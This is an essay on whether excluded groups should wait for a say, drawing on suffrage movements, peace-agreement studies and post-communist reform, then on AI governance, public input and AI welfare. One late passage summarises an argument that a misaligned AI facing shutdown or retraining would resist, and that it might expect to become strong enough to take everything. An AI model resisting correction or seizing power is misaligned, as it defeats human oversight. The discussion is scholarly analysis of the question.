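| South African women | The ANC, until 1990 | The end of white rule | From 1990, equality | A cross-party coalition, places in the talks, votes | Constitutional equality in 1994 |

Surprisingly few of these groups were given a definite promise. People remember Phillips and the FLN for betraying women, but Phillips had offered women only a hope, and the FLN hardly even that. A group that is asked to wait might first find out whether it is being offered anything.

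Randolph, Ambedkar and the South African women did best, and all of them got terms in writing while the other side still needed something from them. This fits the theory of why people disbelieve promises about the future. It also fits the explanation that strong groups win more than weak ones regardless of timing. A group with enough leverage to refuse to wait might also have had enough to make the other side keep its promises if it had waited.

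Refusing to wait isn't sufficient. Stanton and Anthony refused, and American women still waited another fifty years for the vote. Their refusal may even have set them back, since it split the movement and drove away allies. Douglass wanted them to support the Fifteenth Amendment and immediately start working for another that would give women the vote. That might have served them better than either silence or opposition.

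These groups could also try again, which people affected by AI might not be able to do. Algerian women were still half of the population after 1962, and they protested in 1981 and campaigned for the changes of 2005. An employee whose skills a hospital or port no longer needs is in a weaker position when asking again. The cases are therefore a somewhat optimistic guide to what happens when the transition removes a group's economic importance.

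### Why five cases prove no rule

These cases are famous because people tell them as stories about waiting. People tell the bitter ones more often, because a group that gets what it was promised has little reason to keep bringing it up. Suppose 100 groups agree to wait, and 60 later get what they wanted. If historians write about half of the 40 disappointed groups but only a tenth of the satisfied ones, readers will find 20 stories of failure and six of success. They will conclude that waiting fails more than three-quarters of the time, when the true rate is 40 percent.

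Someone who cited only Britain and Tunisia could make waiting look sensible. Most British suffrage campaigners suspended their militant protests when war broke out in 1914. Most women over 30 got the vote in 1918, and women got it on the same terms as men in 1928. Tunisia became independent in March 1956, and by August its leader, Habib Bourguiba, had issued a family law that banned polygamy. Tunisian women had much less leverage than South African women did in 1993, and Bourguiba acted mainly because he wanted a modern state.

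Comparing Tunisia with Algeria doesn't show how much of the outcome was due to the delay itself. The two countries also differed in how they became independent, who led them and how much support conservative religious movements had. With so few countries to compare, we can't separate the effects of these differences from that of the delay.

The cases also influenced one another, so they are weaker evidence than five independent cases would be. In its 1990 statement, the ANC appealed to what had happened in other societies. Sajed describes how Palestinian women in the 1987–1993 uprising treated Algeria as a warning, and one woman in Gaza told a researcher that they wouldn't let what had happened in Algiers happen to them. If South African women did better partly because they had seen other women lose, later groups may do better than the record suggests, at least where they have time to learn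 from earlier cases.

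## What studies of peace agreements and political transitions show about order

It is hard to tell from only a handful of movements how much of a group's disappointment came from waiting. Political scientists have collected more cases of civil wars that ended in a peace agreement, dictatorships that began to hold elections, and communist countries that built market economies. In all three settings, somebody argued that a few people should settle the essentials first and deal with everyone else's claims later.

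### Who takes part in a peace agreement

In *Anchoring the Peace*, Nilsson (2012) reports what she calls the first statistical study of whether peace lasts longer when the agreement includes civil society (voluntary groups such as churches, trade unions and women's organisations). According to a summary by Conciliation Resources, a peacebuilding charity, she looked at 83 agreements from 40 civil wars between 1989 and 2004. Civil society had some role in 28 of them, and in those the risk that the signatories would return to fighting was 64 percent lower. The link held when she allowed for the country's economic development and the war's length and intensity.

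If an agreement has a 10 percent chance of collapsing each year, it has about a 35 percent chance of lasting ten years. Cutting the yearly risk by 64 percent raises that chance to about 69 percent.

But Nilsson counted civil society as included if it had helped to draft the agreement or if the text only said it would take part afterwards. Her figure therefore can't show whether promising groups a later role works as well as including them in the talks. In 22 of the 28 cases, the agreement also included at least one political party, which may explain part of the result.

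*Women's Participation in Peace Negotiations and the Durability of Peace* (Krause, Krause and Bränfors, 2018) used a stricter measure. It counted only women who signed an agreement for a government, a rebel group or local civil society, on the assumption that a woman who signed had probably had some influence. The data cover 82 agreements in 42 conflicts between 1989 and 2011. Women signed only 13 of these agreements, all from six peace processes: the Democratic Republic of Congo, El Salvador, Guatemala, Liberia, Northern Ireland and Papua New Guinea.

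The chance of no renewed fighting after 20 years was about 70 percent when women had signed the peace agreement, compared with about 25 percent when they hadn't. After adjusting for things like national income, democracy and power-sharing, Krause and colleagues estimate that women's signatures were associated with a 90 to 95 percent lower risk of renewed fighting at any given time. This estimate is too large to take literally. With six peace processes, one more failure would lower the success rate by 17 percentage points.

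Their explanation is that women at the talks kept in touch with women's groups outside. In Guatemala, Luz Méndez, a negotiator for the rebels, met regularly with groups that had no seat at the talks, and the agreement gave women equal access to land and credit. After Liberia's 2003 agreement, women activists ran workshops to explain the text, and when disarmament stalled they went to the camps and persuaded fighters to hand in their weapons. After ten years, the parties had carried out a median of 89 percent of the terms in the five comprehensive agreements that women had signed, and 77 percent in the other 29. The explanation fits Papua New Guinea less well, because the only woman delegate there had strong links to women's groups but little effect on the terms.

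Krause and colleagues also tested Nilsson's result more recently and found no significant benefit when an agreement's text provided for including civil society. In the version with all their control variables, such agreements broke down sooner, though this effect was no longer significant when they left out women's signatures. The two measures are hard to separate because all six peace processes with women signatories also provided for civil society. Nilsson (2026), in *Impact of civil society on peace agreements*, now reviews the disadvantages of inclusion along with the advantages.

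### Easier conflicts may admit more people

Inclusion could be correlated with lasting peace without causing it. Two sides that are already close to a settlement can more easily include other people in the talks, while sides that hate each other may barely agree to meet.

Imagine 100 peace agreements, half from easy conflicts and half from hard ones. In easy conflicts 90 percent of agreements last, and in hard ones 20 percent, whoever takes part. Outsiders join the talks in 20 easy conflicts but only five hard ones:

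| | Agreements with outsiders | Number that last | Agreements without outsiders | Number that last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy conflicts | 20 | 18 | 30 | 27 |
| Hard conflicts | 5 | 1 | 45 | 9 |
| All conflicts | 25 | 19 (76 percent) | 75 | 36 (48 percent) |

Peace seems much more durable with outsiders present, even if they made no difference in either easy or hard conflicts. Comparing easy conflicts only with other easy ones would reveal the lack of effect. Statistical controls are meant to make this kind of comparison, but they work only for factors somebody has measured, such as a country's income, and not for a rebel commander's private willingness to compromise.

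Krause and colleagues admit that they can't rule this problem out, and they had too few cases for the more advanced tests. They think it unlikely to explain the whole result, since women got into the talks by different routes. Some came from rebel groups, some from governments, and in Liberia they got in through mass protest. This variety helps their case a little, but an easy conflict could have made all of those routes easier.

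The bias could instead make inclusion look less beneficial in the raw numbers than it is. Peacekeepers tend to go to the most difficult places, and foreign mediators may also push hardest for inclusion there.

Both samples also contain only signed agreements, so they leave out any talks that collapsed because more participants were included. The studies therefore don't refute the case for a narrow deal when a broad one might not get signed at all.

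### The case for a narrow deal first

*Securing and Sustaining Elite Bargains that Reduce Violent Conflict* (Cheng, Goodhand and Meehan, 2018) makes that argument most fully. The three researchers compared 21 case studies, from Malaya and Vietnam to Libya and South Sudan, that the UK government's Stabilisation Unit had commissioned from country experts. They conclude that large-scale violence subsides only when the division of offices, money and opportunities matches the power each group actually has. A militia leader who could restart the war won't accept a constitution that leaves him with nothing. Pushing for big changes too quickly widens the gap between the formal rules and the real balance of power, which makes a return to fighting more likely.

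But Cheng and colleagues found that when narrow deals hold, the most common result is what they call elite capture, in which the people who made the deal keep most of the benefits of peace. They explain that these people often agreed to stop fighting because they expected to profit. None of the 21 cases moved straight from war to an inclusive peace. In a King's College London (2018) article on the research, Cheng complained that governments still make policy on armed conflict "as if all good things go together".

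We can't tell from these cases how often narrow deals succeed, because the Stabilisation Unit chose them for their variety. The real balance of power is also hard to measure, so people may assume that any deal that collapsed didn't match it. No case could then count against the theory.

Krause and colleagues include Guatemala among the six peace processes in which women signed the agreement, and they count it as a success because the war didn't resume. Cheng and colleagues list it as an example of elite capture and note that violent deaths were higher in the years after the agreement than in the years before. So a peace can last for decades without giving most people what they hoped for, and a study that measures only whether war resumed won't show this.

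The World Bank's *World Development Report 2011* takes a middle position, recommending "inclusive-enough" coalitions, which contain the parties needed to carry out the first steps of reform but not necessarily everybody. Agreements among a few leaders, as in Somalia, are generally short-lived because they depend on particular people and can't adapt when one of them dies or a new source of money appears. The report puts security, justice and jobs first and would phase in most other reforms, including political reform and changing attitudes towards marginalised groups. It makes an exception where exclusion from politics was the overriding grievance, in which case quick elections make sense.

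The advice to be "inclusive enough" is sensible but hard to apply in advance, because nobody knows exactly who was needed until the agreement has held or failed. The report also draws many of its lessons from countries that did well, such as Chile, Ghana and Northern Ireland, and would be less likely to include countries that followed the same steps and failed.

### How too many demands can sink a negotiation

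Small demands can prevent a peace deal when several groups can each block it. Suppose peace is worth 100 in total to a country, and the government and the rebels each expect 40 from fighting on. Each will insist on at least 40, which leaves 20. If three more groups join, and each wants 10 and can block the agreement, the demands add up to 110 and there is no deal. David Cunningham found in a 2006 study that civil wars last longer when more groups have the power to block a settlement.

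The problem in the example is the veto, not the number of participants. Guatemala gave 82 civil society organisations an assembly that could send non-binding proposals to the negotiators, and some of those proposals shaped the final agreements. But the negotiators could have ignored the assembly, so a group that accepts this arrangement needs some other way to make itself heard.

Newcomers can also increase the total value of peace. If the three groups persuade their members to pay taxes and hand in weapons, peace might be worth 120, enough to meet everyone's demands. Wanis-St. John and Kew (2008), in *Civil Society and Peace Negotiations*, accept that excluding civil society may streamline the talks, but they think doing so also has drawbacks. In Oxfam's *Should the UK (or other aid donors) ‘hold its nose’ and support an unjust end to civil wars?*, a former diplomat makes a similar objection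 to the elite-bargains research. She writes that deals are often hollow when negotiators don't answer to the people they claim to represent.

Whether to add a party to negotiations depends on what it would block and what it would contribute, and both can change. A union may be an obstacle to a ceasefire this week but essential to the budget six months later. That is a fair reason to keep the ceasefire talks small, but not to let the same small group write the budget.

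### Should institutions come before elections?

People living under dictatorships have also been told to wait for the vote until their country is ready. The best-known academic support for this advice comes from Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder, who reported in a 1995 article that countries that went straight from full autocracy to mass democracy were about twice as likely to fight a war in the following decade as countries that stayed autocratic. In later work, they attributed most of the danger to incomplete transitions in countries with weak institutions. Without reliable courts or newspapers, a politician who suddenly has to win votes may find it easiest to stir up hatred of a minority or a neighbouring country.

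Carothers (2007), in *How Democracies Emerge*, called this kind of advice the "sequencing" fallacy. His main objection is that it relies on autocrats to build institutions they have good reason not to create, since impartial judges could rule against them and a civil service with its own authority could refuse their orders. Waiting for autocrats to build these institutions may postpone democracy forever. According to World Bank figures, a fragile state matching the pace of the 20 fastest reformers of the twentieth century would still need 41 years to reach a basic standard of the rule of law, and even the single fastest pace would take 17.

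Carothers accepts that a country needs a state that can perform minimal functions and has a monopoly of force, but he doesn't think it needs capable and impartial institutions before it starts to democratize. He recommends gradualism, which means beginning early with small steps, such as local elections or room for independent media, and building from there. He thinks a rapid move to free elections is right for only a few countries.

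Mansfield and Snyder (2007), in *The Sequencing “Fallacy”*, replied that the wrong order causes lasting damage as well as bloodshed, because early elections can mobilise illiberal movements that then block democracy for a long time. Carothers answered that they had misdescribed his position and hadn't dealt with his central point about autocrats. He seems right that this is the harder question for them. Autocrats can build effective states before fully competitive elections, as they did in South Korea and Taiwan. But Carothers argued from cases and general reasoning and did not count how many autocrats build courts.

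The statistical evidence for the war argument has also weakened. Narang and Nelson re-examined it in *Who Are These Belligerent Democratizers?* (2009) and found hardly any cases in which a country with weak institutions and an incomplete transition had gone to war with another state. The statistical link depended entirely on the break-up of the Ottoman Empire before the First World War.

The evidence on civil war is better for Snyder's side. In *Time to Kill* (2013), Dawn Brancati and Snyder studied civil wars that had ended since 1945 and found that holding elections soon afterwards generally made renewed fighting more likely. For example, Lakhdar Brahimi, a former UN envoy to Iraq, writes in the World Bank report that the country's 2005 election increased sectarian violence. But Brancati and Snyder found that the danger was smaller where one side had clearly won, fighters had disarmed,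 peacekeepers were present or the parties shared power. Governments and mediators choose election dates for reasons of their own, so this isn't an experiment either. Still, these conditions are more useful than a general instruction to wait, because people can check, for instance, whether fighters have disarmed.

### Winners who stop halfway

Many economists gave post-communist governments the same kind of advice in the early 1990s. They expected market reforms to hurt most people before helping them, so they wanted reformers to act quickly and keep some distance from angry voters. They thought public input could wait until the benefits arrived.

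In *Winners Take All* (1998), Joel Hellman argued that the main threat to reform came from people who had already gained from its first steps. They included managers who had taken over state firms and were stripping their assets, bankers who profited from monetary instability, and local officials who kept competitors out of their regions.

Take a government that frees foreign trade but keeps the domestic price of metal low. A manager with an export licence can buy a tonne at home for 100 and sell it abroad for 1,000. Freeing the domestic price would end this, so the manager who welcomed the first reform will fight the second. The yearly gains, compared with no reform at all, might look like this:

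| Stage of reform | Licensed managers | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial | 50 | −30 | 20 |
| Full | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Finishing the reform would gain everyone else 110 a year but cost the managers 30. The managers could spend almost all of that 30 on lobbying against it and still come out ahead, and there are few enough of them to organise. The 110 is spread over millions of people who may not know why they are poor. The country can therefore get stuck partway, in what Hellman called a partial reform equilibrium. The managers don't want to go back to communism, so the situation doesn't look like a failed reform to them.

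Hellman compared post-communist countries using the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development's ratings of their progress on reform. Countries with more political competition adopted broader reforms and kept them, presumably because early winners found it harder to keep their influence over a government that could lose the next election. If angry voters had been the main obstacle to reform, governments well protected from them should have reformed most instead.

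Inequality figures collected by the economist Branko Milanovic fit this account. He used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everybody has the same income and 100 if one person has all of it. Between the late 1980s and the mid-1990s, it rose from 24 to 48 in Russia and from 23 to 47 in Ukraine, both partial reformers. It rose far less in Poland, which reformed much further (26 to 28), and in Belarus, which reformed very little (23 to 28).

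There are only about 25 post-communist countries, though, and the successful ones had other advantages. Poland and Hungary were close to Western markets and could hope to join the European Union, which might explain both their competitive politics and their reforms. Hellman's data also stop in the 1990s, too early to tell whether the stuck countries would stay stuck. Some didn't, including Bulgaria, which reformed quickly after an economic collapse in 1996 and 1997.

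Later research mostly supports the mechanism. Hellman, Geraint Jones and Daniel Kaufmann used a 1999 survey of firms in 22 of these countries to study companies that paid officials to shape laws. Where this was common, the companies that paid grew faster, but firms in general did worse. However, in *Building States and Markets after Communism* (2010), Timothy Frye studied 25 countries from 1990 to 2004 and found that democracy went with more reform when the main parties were fairly close together, but that this link weakened as politics became more polarised. Giving voters a say early seems to help most where the next government won't reverse the reforms.

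Hellman's mechanism also suggests that the case for narrow bargains misses a problem, because the first deal enriches the people who would have to agree to later ones. Cheng and colleagues hope that a first deal can lead to a series of small further bargains that gradually let more people in, and this may still happen.

### How much of this applies to AI

The studies give fairly good support to keeping a small, urgent negotiation small, but much less to postponing everything else until it has succeeded. The evidence that early inclusion makes peace last is suggestive at best. The evidence that early winners obstruct later reform has held up better, but only for a limited set of countries.

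A narrow peace deal can stop people from killing each other, which immediately benefits even those it leaves out. Few decisions about AI can justify exclusion in this way. Two governments setting up a hotline for AI accidents might be able to, and they would be right not to invite fifty other parties to the first meeting. A company choosing software to assess job applicants isn't preventing violence, so the employees it excludes get much less in return.

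Armed groups also have to consent to peace because they can go on fighting. AI companies have money, expertise and the option of moving some of their work abroad, but a country with functioning courts can pass a law they dislike. The advice to satisfy the powerful first is therefore weaker for AI rules than for a ceasefire, at least while governments keep that ability. Mansfield and Snyder's worry about countries without courts or a working civil service also applies less to the United States and the European Union, which have both. They may lack staff who understand AI, but they can hire them in less time than it takes to build those institutions.

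Hellman's argument is the easiest to apply to AI because it requires no war or dictator. It needs only a two-part reform in which the people who profit from the first part have enough influence to stop the second. Suppose a health ministry gives AI suppliers access to patient records this year and promises independent audits and a patients' board in two years. The suppliers may never want the audits, and by the time the audits are due, they will have two years of profits to spend on opposing them. If the ministry instead made access depend on the audits, suppliers who wanted access would have a reason to help the auditors get started.

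## Whether the public's say over AI can come later

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill would postpone decisions about what humanity should do with the rest of the universe so that more people can take part in them. They think that deciding soon would exclude nearly everyone who will ever have a view on the matter. A company that postpones a patients' board, by contrast, usually wants fewer people involved.

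### The long reflection

Proponents of this delay call it the long reflection. According to EA Forum's *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry by members of the effective altruism movement, humanity would first reduce the risk of its own destruction to an acceptable level. It would then spend a long time working out what is truly valuable before starting any ambitious project it might be unable to reverse, such as settling space. Ord has suggested centuries or more for this, and MacAskill has mentioned perhaps a million years.

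People born in the year 3000 can't vote in 2040, so the only way to give them a say on an irreversible choice is to leave it open. Waiting may also suit people who disagree today. A Catholic and an atheist, for example, could both accept it because neither would have lost. *For A Deep Reflection* adds that humans are probably not the best possible decision-makers, so it is worth waiting for better ones before making a choice that will matter for billions of years.

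Future people can make the choice only if civilisation survives and nobody takes the choice away from them. A commenter on *For A Deep Reflection* pointed out that everyone might die during the reflection. Suppose the chance of extinction or permanent dictatorship is one in 10,000 each year. Humanity would then have a 99 percent chance of avoiding both during a century of reflection, but only a 37 percent chance over 10,000 years. It would have to reduce the yearly risk to about one in 95,000 to raise the 10,000-year chance to 90 percent.

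Somebody would also have to govern in the meantime. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, the economist Hanson (2021) objects to the power this would require. In passages reproduced in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he writes that small local choices often add up within a few decades to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. He argues that preventing such changes for centuries would take global coordination "vastly stronger and more intrusive" than preventing a nuclear war. The spread of cars was one such change. Millions of families bought one, and shops and jobs moved to suit them. An authority that wanted to keep the older kind of city available would have had to control where people lived and shopped.

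Another problem, according to the EA Forum entry, is that virtually eliminating the risk of extinction before the reflection would almost certainly require large, irreversible decisions about space, global governance and the enhancement of human minds, which people meant to leave for the reflection itself. A world government strong enough to stop anyone from building dangerous AI would already have settled a good deal about how humanity lives. Its officials would also decide which changes count as irreversible, and so which ones to forbid. If they refused to let a woman settle on Mars in 2150, they would have made that decision for her, even if they had promised her descendants a choice.

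*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* warns that restrictions during the wait could damage moral progress. That seems plausible, because people often change their minds about ethics after seeing something new tried. Wyoming Territory let women vote in 1869, and the rest of the United States could watch what happened. An authority responsible for preventing lasting changes might have stopped the experiment.

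*The Long (Self-)Correction* doubts that humans are fit to do the reflecting. It argues that they are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy and don't realise how bad they are. Correcting these flaws would itself be a long process that might not succeed. This is a good reason to be modest about any grand plan, but the correction would give the interim authorities even more power, since someone would have to decide what counts as a flaw.

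The long reflection makes more sense as a short list of things to postpone than as a general freeze. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a ban on probes leaving the Solar System, which would restrict a few governments and companies and almost no one else. MacAskill has more recently asked how widely power should be spread before humanity makes its biggest decisions. Spreading power would partly answer the critics, because an interim government with many independent centres of power would find it harder to decide everything for everyone.

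### Present harms and extinction

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for stealing watches, because facial recognition software had wrongly matched his driving-licence photo to a shoplifter. He sued, but the city did not agree until 2024 that officers would no longer arrest people solely because of such a match. Critics of extinction-focused policy say people like Williams are being told to wait while experts discuss a disaster that may never happen.

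In a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the journal *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said in a 2024 interview, quoted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), that putting all the focus on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". Before Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, more than 100 unions, charities and other signatories complained about the guest list and wrote that the summit had "marginalised" the communities and workers most affected by AI.

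Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation published a 2023 statement on extinction risk signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, replied that societies can manage several risks at once. He thought it would be as reckless to prioritise only present harms as to ignore them. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price similarly asks why we shouldn't care about "both kinds of AI risks". An extinction-level catastrophe would also kill the people whom unfair AI systems already harm, so they have as much reason as anyone to want it prevented.

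Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025, to test whether talk of extinction from AI distracts the public from its immediate harms. Those who read headlines about catastrophic AI risk became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. People were more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

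This is good evidence about what the public worries about, but weaker evidence about governments, which have limited staff and money. Price acknowledges that resource allocation raises questions. If a regulator has 50 technical staff and assigns 45 of them to testing whether models help people make bioweapons, only five are left to check hiring software, even if everyone cares about both. Some measures help with both kinds of harm, such as incident reports, access for outside auditors and protection for whistleblowers. Other measures compete for staff and money, so a critic who suspects that a regulator puts present harms second should check its budget as well as its public statements.

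Either position can be convenient for an AI company, though that isn't evidence of how large the risks are. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reports that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said AI's current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. A company could use that view to resist a limit on its next model, while another could talk about superintelligence to avoid questions about its hiring software.

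The complaint about who was invited is harder to answer than the complaint about distraction. A meeting about catastrophic risk can still include a union representative. A rule against arresting people on the basis of a software match did not require a breakthrough in controlling superintelligence, so there was little to learn by making Williams wait.

### What public input has changed

In 1969 the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein described public participation as a ladder. On the lowest rungs, officials manipulate people or try to cure them of their complaints. On the middle rungs, officials inform and consult people. She called this tokenism when nothing guarantees that anyone will act on what people say. On the highest rungs, citizens share the decision or make it themselves.

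In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept statements that people with different outlooks agreed on and used them to write a constitution, the list of principles a model is trained to follow. Roughly half of it overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. A small model trained on the public version showed less bias on a standard test than one trained on the company's version, and the two were about equally good at language and mathematics.

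The participants' influence on Anthropic's products was much smaller. When the company released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from this research encouraging respect for disability rights. Disabled users may have benefited from this change, but the participants couldn't make Anthropic adopt anything. Selecting principles that people agree on also tends to exclude disputed questions, which are the ones a democracy most needs a fair way to decide.

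OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people from various countries to rank possible chatbot answers, and compared their rankings with its Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. Most of the views matched the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI changed some passages and left others unchanged. Publishing its reasons makes the exercise easier to criticise, but the company chose the questions and had the final say on the answers.

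Experts in Europe consider public participation in AI governance more desirable than probable. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-round survey of 29 researchers, officials and others in mid-2024. On a scale of 1 to 5, experts in the first round rated new mechanisms such as citizen panels in the EU at 4.14 for desirability and 2.82 for probability. Citizen participation came last when they ranked five priorities for AI governance, but its average rank of 3.14 was close to the 2.81 for the top priority, which was making AI systems transparent, fair and trustworthy. Ten of the 22 respondents in that round also named the lack of ways for citizens to take part as one of the three most important gaps in the EU's approach.

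Many of the experts said that organisers should use participation where it could be effective and avoid tokenism. One thought it even more important to define the procedures that public input would feed into. Suggested opportunities included the European Parliament, the writing of technical standards, and consultations by the EU's AI Office. The survey shows what people close to policy thought, and only three of the 41 responses came from industry. The 174 invited experts who did not answer may care less about the subject than those who did. The gap between desirability and probability could be partly self-fulfilling, since an official who thinks citizen panels are unlikely has little reason to budget for them.

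### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The same European experts rated broad cooperation through the United Nations lowest of five international options, at 2.79 out of 5. But the UN reaches countries that other forums leave out. According to a Fudan University article, the UN counted 118 countries that had not taken part in any influential international process on AI governance.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI. Its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 members who serve as individuals, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation. The panel writes one main report a year, which must be "non-prescriptive". The dialogue meets for up to two days a year, and its two chairs write a summary. Neither body may deal with military AI.

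The Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The large majority means less than it seems to, because the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, according to the panel's figures in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

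The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. In its announcement, the United Nations (2026) raised the familiar worry that clear evidence may come too late. Secretary-General António Guterres said that the longer AI advances without shared rules, "the less say governments and people will have in the ...".

The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. That is a large turnout for a first meeting, but it left little time for each participant. If every national delegation had spoken for five minutes, they would have needed more than 13 hours.

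Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, described the dialogue as a place "where every government has a seat at the table", in a statement published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. But a government's seat doesn't necessarily give the people it governs a say. In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions welcomed the meeting but said that women and Indigenous Peoples were insufficiently represented and had few chances to engage directly with governments. They asked the UN to give speakers at least two weeks' notice of panel changes and to help participants from poorer countries get visas, without which they can't take part in person.

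UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement from the chairs' summary, including the protection of human rights, especially children's, and the view that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. None of this obliges a company to change a product. But it would be unfair to expect binding rules from a first meeting, and a shared scientific report may be very useful to a country that can't afford its own experts. The next dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, when its chairs are supposed to seek common understandings among governments. The Assembly may then reconsider whether and how the panel and dialogue continue, so they could lose their mandate before they gain any real power.

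Hollywood's screenwriters won enforceable rules on AI in 2023 without taking part in international talks. After a 148-day strike, their union got a contract under which studios can't require writers to use AI and must tell them when material they receive was made with it. The writers had far more leverage than survey participants have because the studios still needed people to write scripts. However, most people affected by AI have no comparable union, and the contract gave viewers no say in what they watch.

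### AI systems as possible claimants

Screenwriters and patients can plainly be harmed, but nobody knows whether an AI system can be. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious, or capable of pursuing their own goals in a way that matters morally. They don't claim that any existing system definitely is. They ask companies to acknowledge the question, start assessing their systems for signs of consciousness, and prepare policies for treating them with appropriate concern.

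Sebo and Long had earlier proposed giving at least some moral consideration to any being with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being conscious. If a million copies of one AI system each had that chance, the expected number of conscious copies would be 1,000. But if one copy is conscious, the others probably are too, so the realistic possibilities are a 99.9 percent chance that none are conscious and a 0.1 percent chance that all million are.

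People who want to settle AI welfare early worry that doing so will be much harder once an industry depends on ignoring the issue. Campaigners for farm animals already face this problem, since treating pigs better would raise the price of pork, which many people buy. A company with a billion AI workers would have an even stronger reason not to find out whether they suffer.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein also give a safety reason for granting AI systems rights early. They propose letting sufficiently capable systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A system whose goals differ from ours has little to lose by resisting if humans can switch it off or retrain it whenever they like, but being able to trade with humans would give it a reason to keep the peace. This would work only if courts enforced an AI's contracts against humans, and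 if the AI didn't expect to become strong enough to take everything anyway.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, thinks work on AI welfare can do harm. In an August 2025 essay he called it "both premature, and frankly dangerous". He expects some people to believe that systems which only seem conscious can suffer, and to campaign for those systems to have rights and even citizenship. He wants companies to avoid building systems that give this impression. A campaign based on a false impression could take attention and legal protection away from people and animals, so his worry doesn't depend on knowing that AI can't be conscious.

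The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel points out that people may do something comparable to slavery, on a vast scale, if they deny rights to AI systems that deserve them, but may sacrifice human lives for machines with no interests if they grant full rights to systems that feel nothing. He recommends not creating systems whose moral status is so unclear. Another philosopher, Thomas Metzinger, proposed in 2021 a ban until 2050 on research that risks creating artificial consciousness. Both proposals would delay the technology so that nobody has to decide on its rights in ignorance, though companies might build such a system without intending to or noticing.

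We can't settle whether AI systems are conscious by asking them. They learn from human writing, which is full of people describing their feelings, and developers can train them to claim or deny consciousness. If an AI were invited to speak for itself on a public panel, its developer might in effect gain a second voice there.

Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against treating AI as a legal person. These laws avoid the danger of granting rights too early, and a later legislature can repeal them. But an AI system harmed in the meantime would have no vote, so it would depend entirely on humans to seek repeal on its behalf.

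How likely consciousness must be to justify a protection depends on the protection. Suppose one would prevent 500 units of harm if a system is conscious. If its burden is 1 unit on the same scale, it is worth having whenever the chance of consciousness is above 0.2 percent. If its burden is 300 units, the chance has to be above 60 percent. Anthropic has begun with measures whose burdens seem fairly small. In 2025 it let some of its Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, and it promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Saving the weights makes it possible to treat a retired model better later. Even that promise could conflict with safety if a government ordered the company to delete a dangerous model.

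Granting AI systems political rights on a guess is much riskier than granting them protection from cruelty, because the new voters could block any attempt to revoke those rights. AI systems can also be copied, so in a town with 10,000 human voters, anyone who could afford to run 10,001 copies of an AI that can vote could win every election.

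## Dates, triggers and guarantees for postponed measures

People who postpone a patients' board, or a decision about AI welfare, need a way to make sure someone returns to it. Constitution-writers have faced this problem for more than two centuries, because they regularly leave questions to later legislatures. Legislatures have neglected enough of these questions to show what tends to go wrong.

### Why constitutions leave questions open

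Ginsburg and Dixon (2011), in *Deciding not to decide*, studied constitutional clauses that mention a subject but leave the details to a later law. For example, El Salvador's 1883 constitution gave every citizen the vote and required the legislature to regulate how it was used. Ginsburg and Dixon checked 981 national constitutions for 120 topics and found that 59 percent left at least one topic to ordinary law, most often the qualifications for citizenship.

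Leaving a question to a later legislature can reduce both decision costs, which are the time and effort of reaching an agreement, and error costs, which are what people lose if the agreed rule turns out to be wrong. Negotiators can often agree that there should be a law before they agree on what it should say, and a later parliament will know more and can correct a mistake with an ordinary majority.

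Kenya's 2010 constitution shows how high decision costs can be. The old constitution didn't mention abortion. Members of parliament added a near-total ban to the new draft, experts then widened the exceptions, and churches campaigned against the whole constitution. It passed with 67 percent of the vote, but Ginsburg and Dixon think the margin would have been wider if the draft had left abortion out.

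In the 1990s, a Taiwanese opposition party pushed for limits on the president's power because it mistakenly expected to do better in parliamentary elections. It won the presidency in 2000 and had to govern under those limits.

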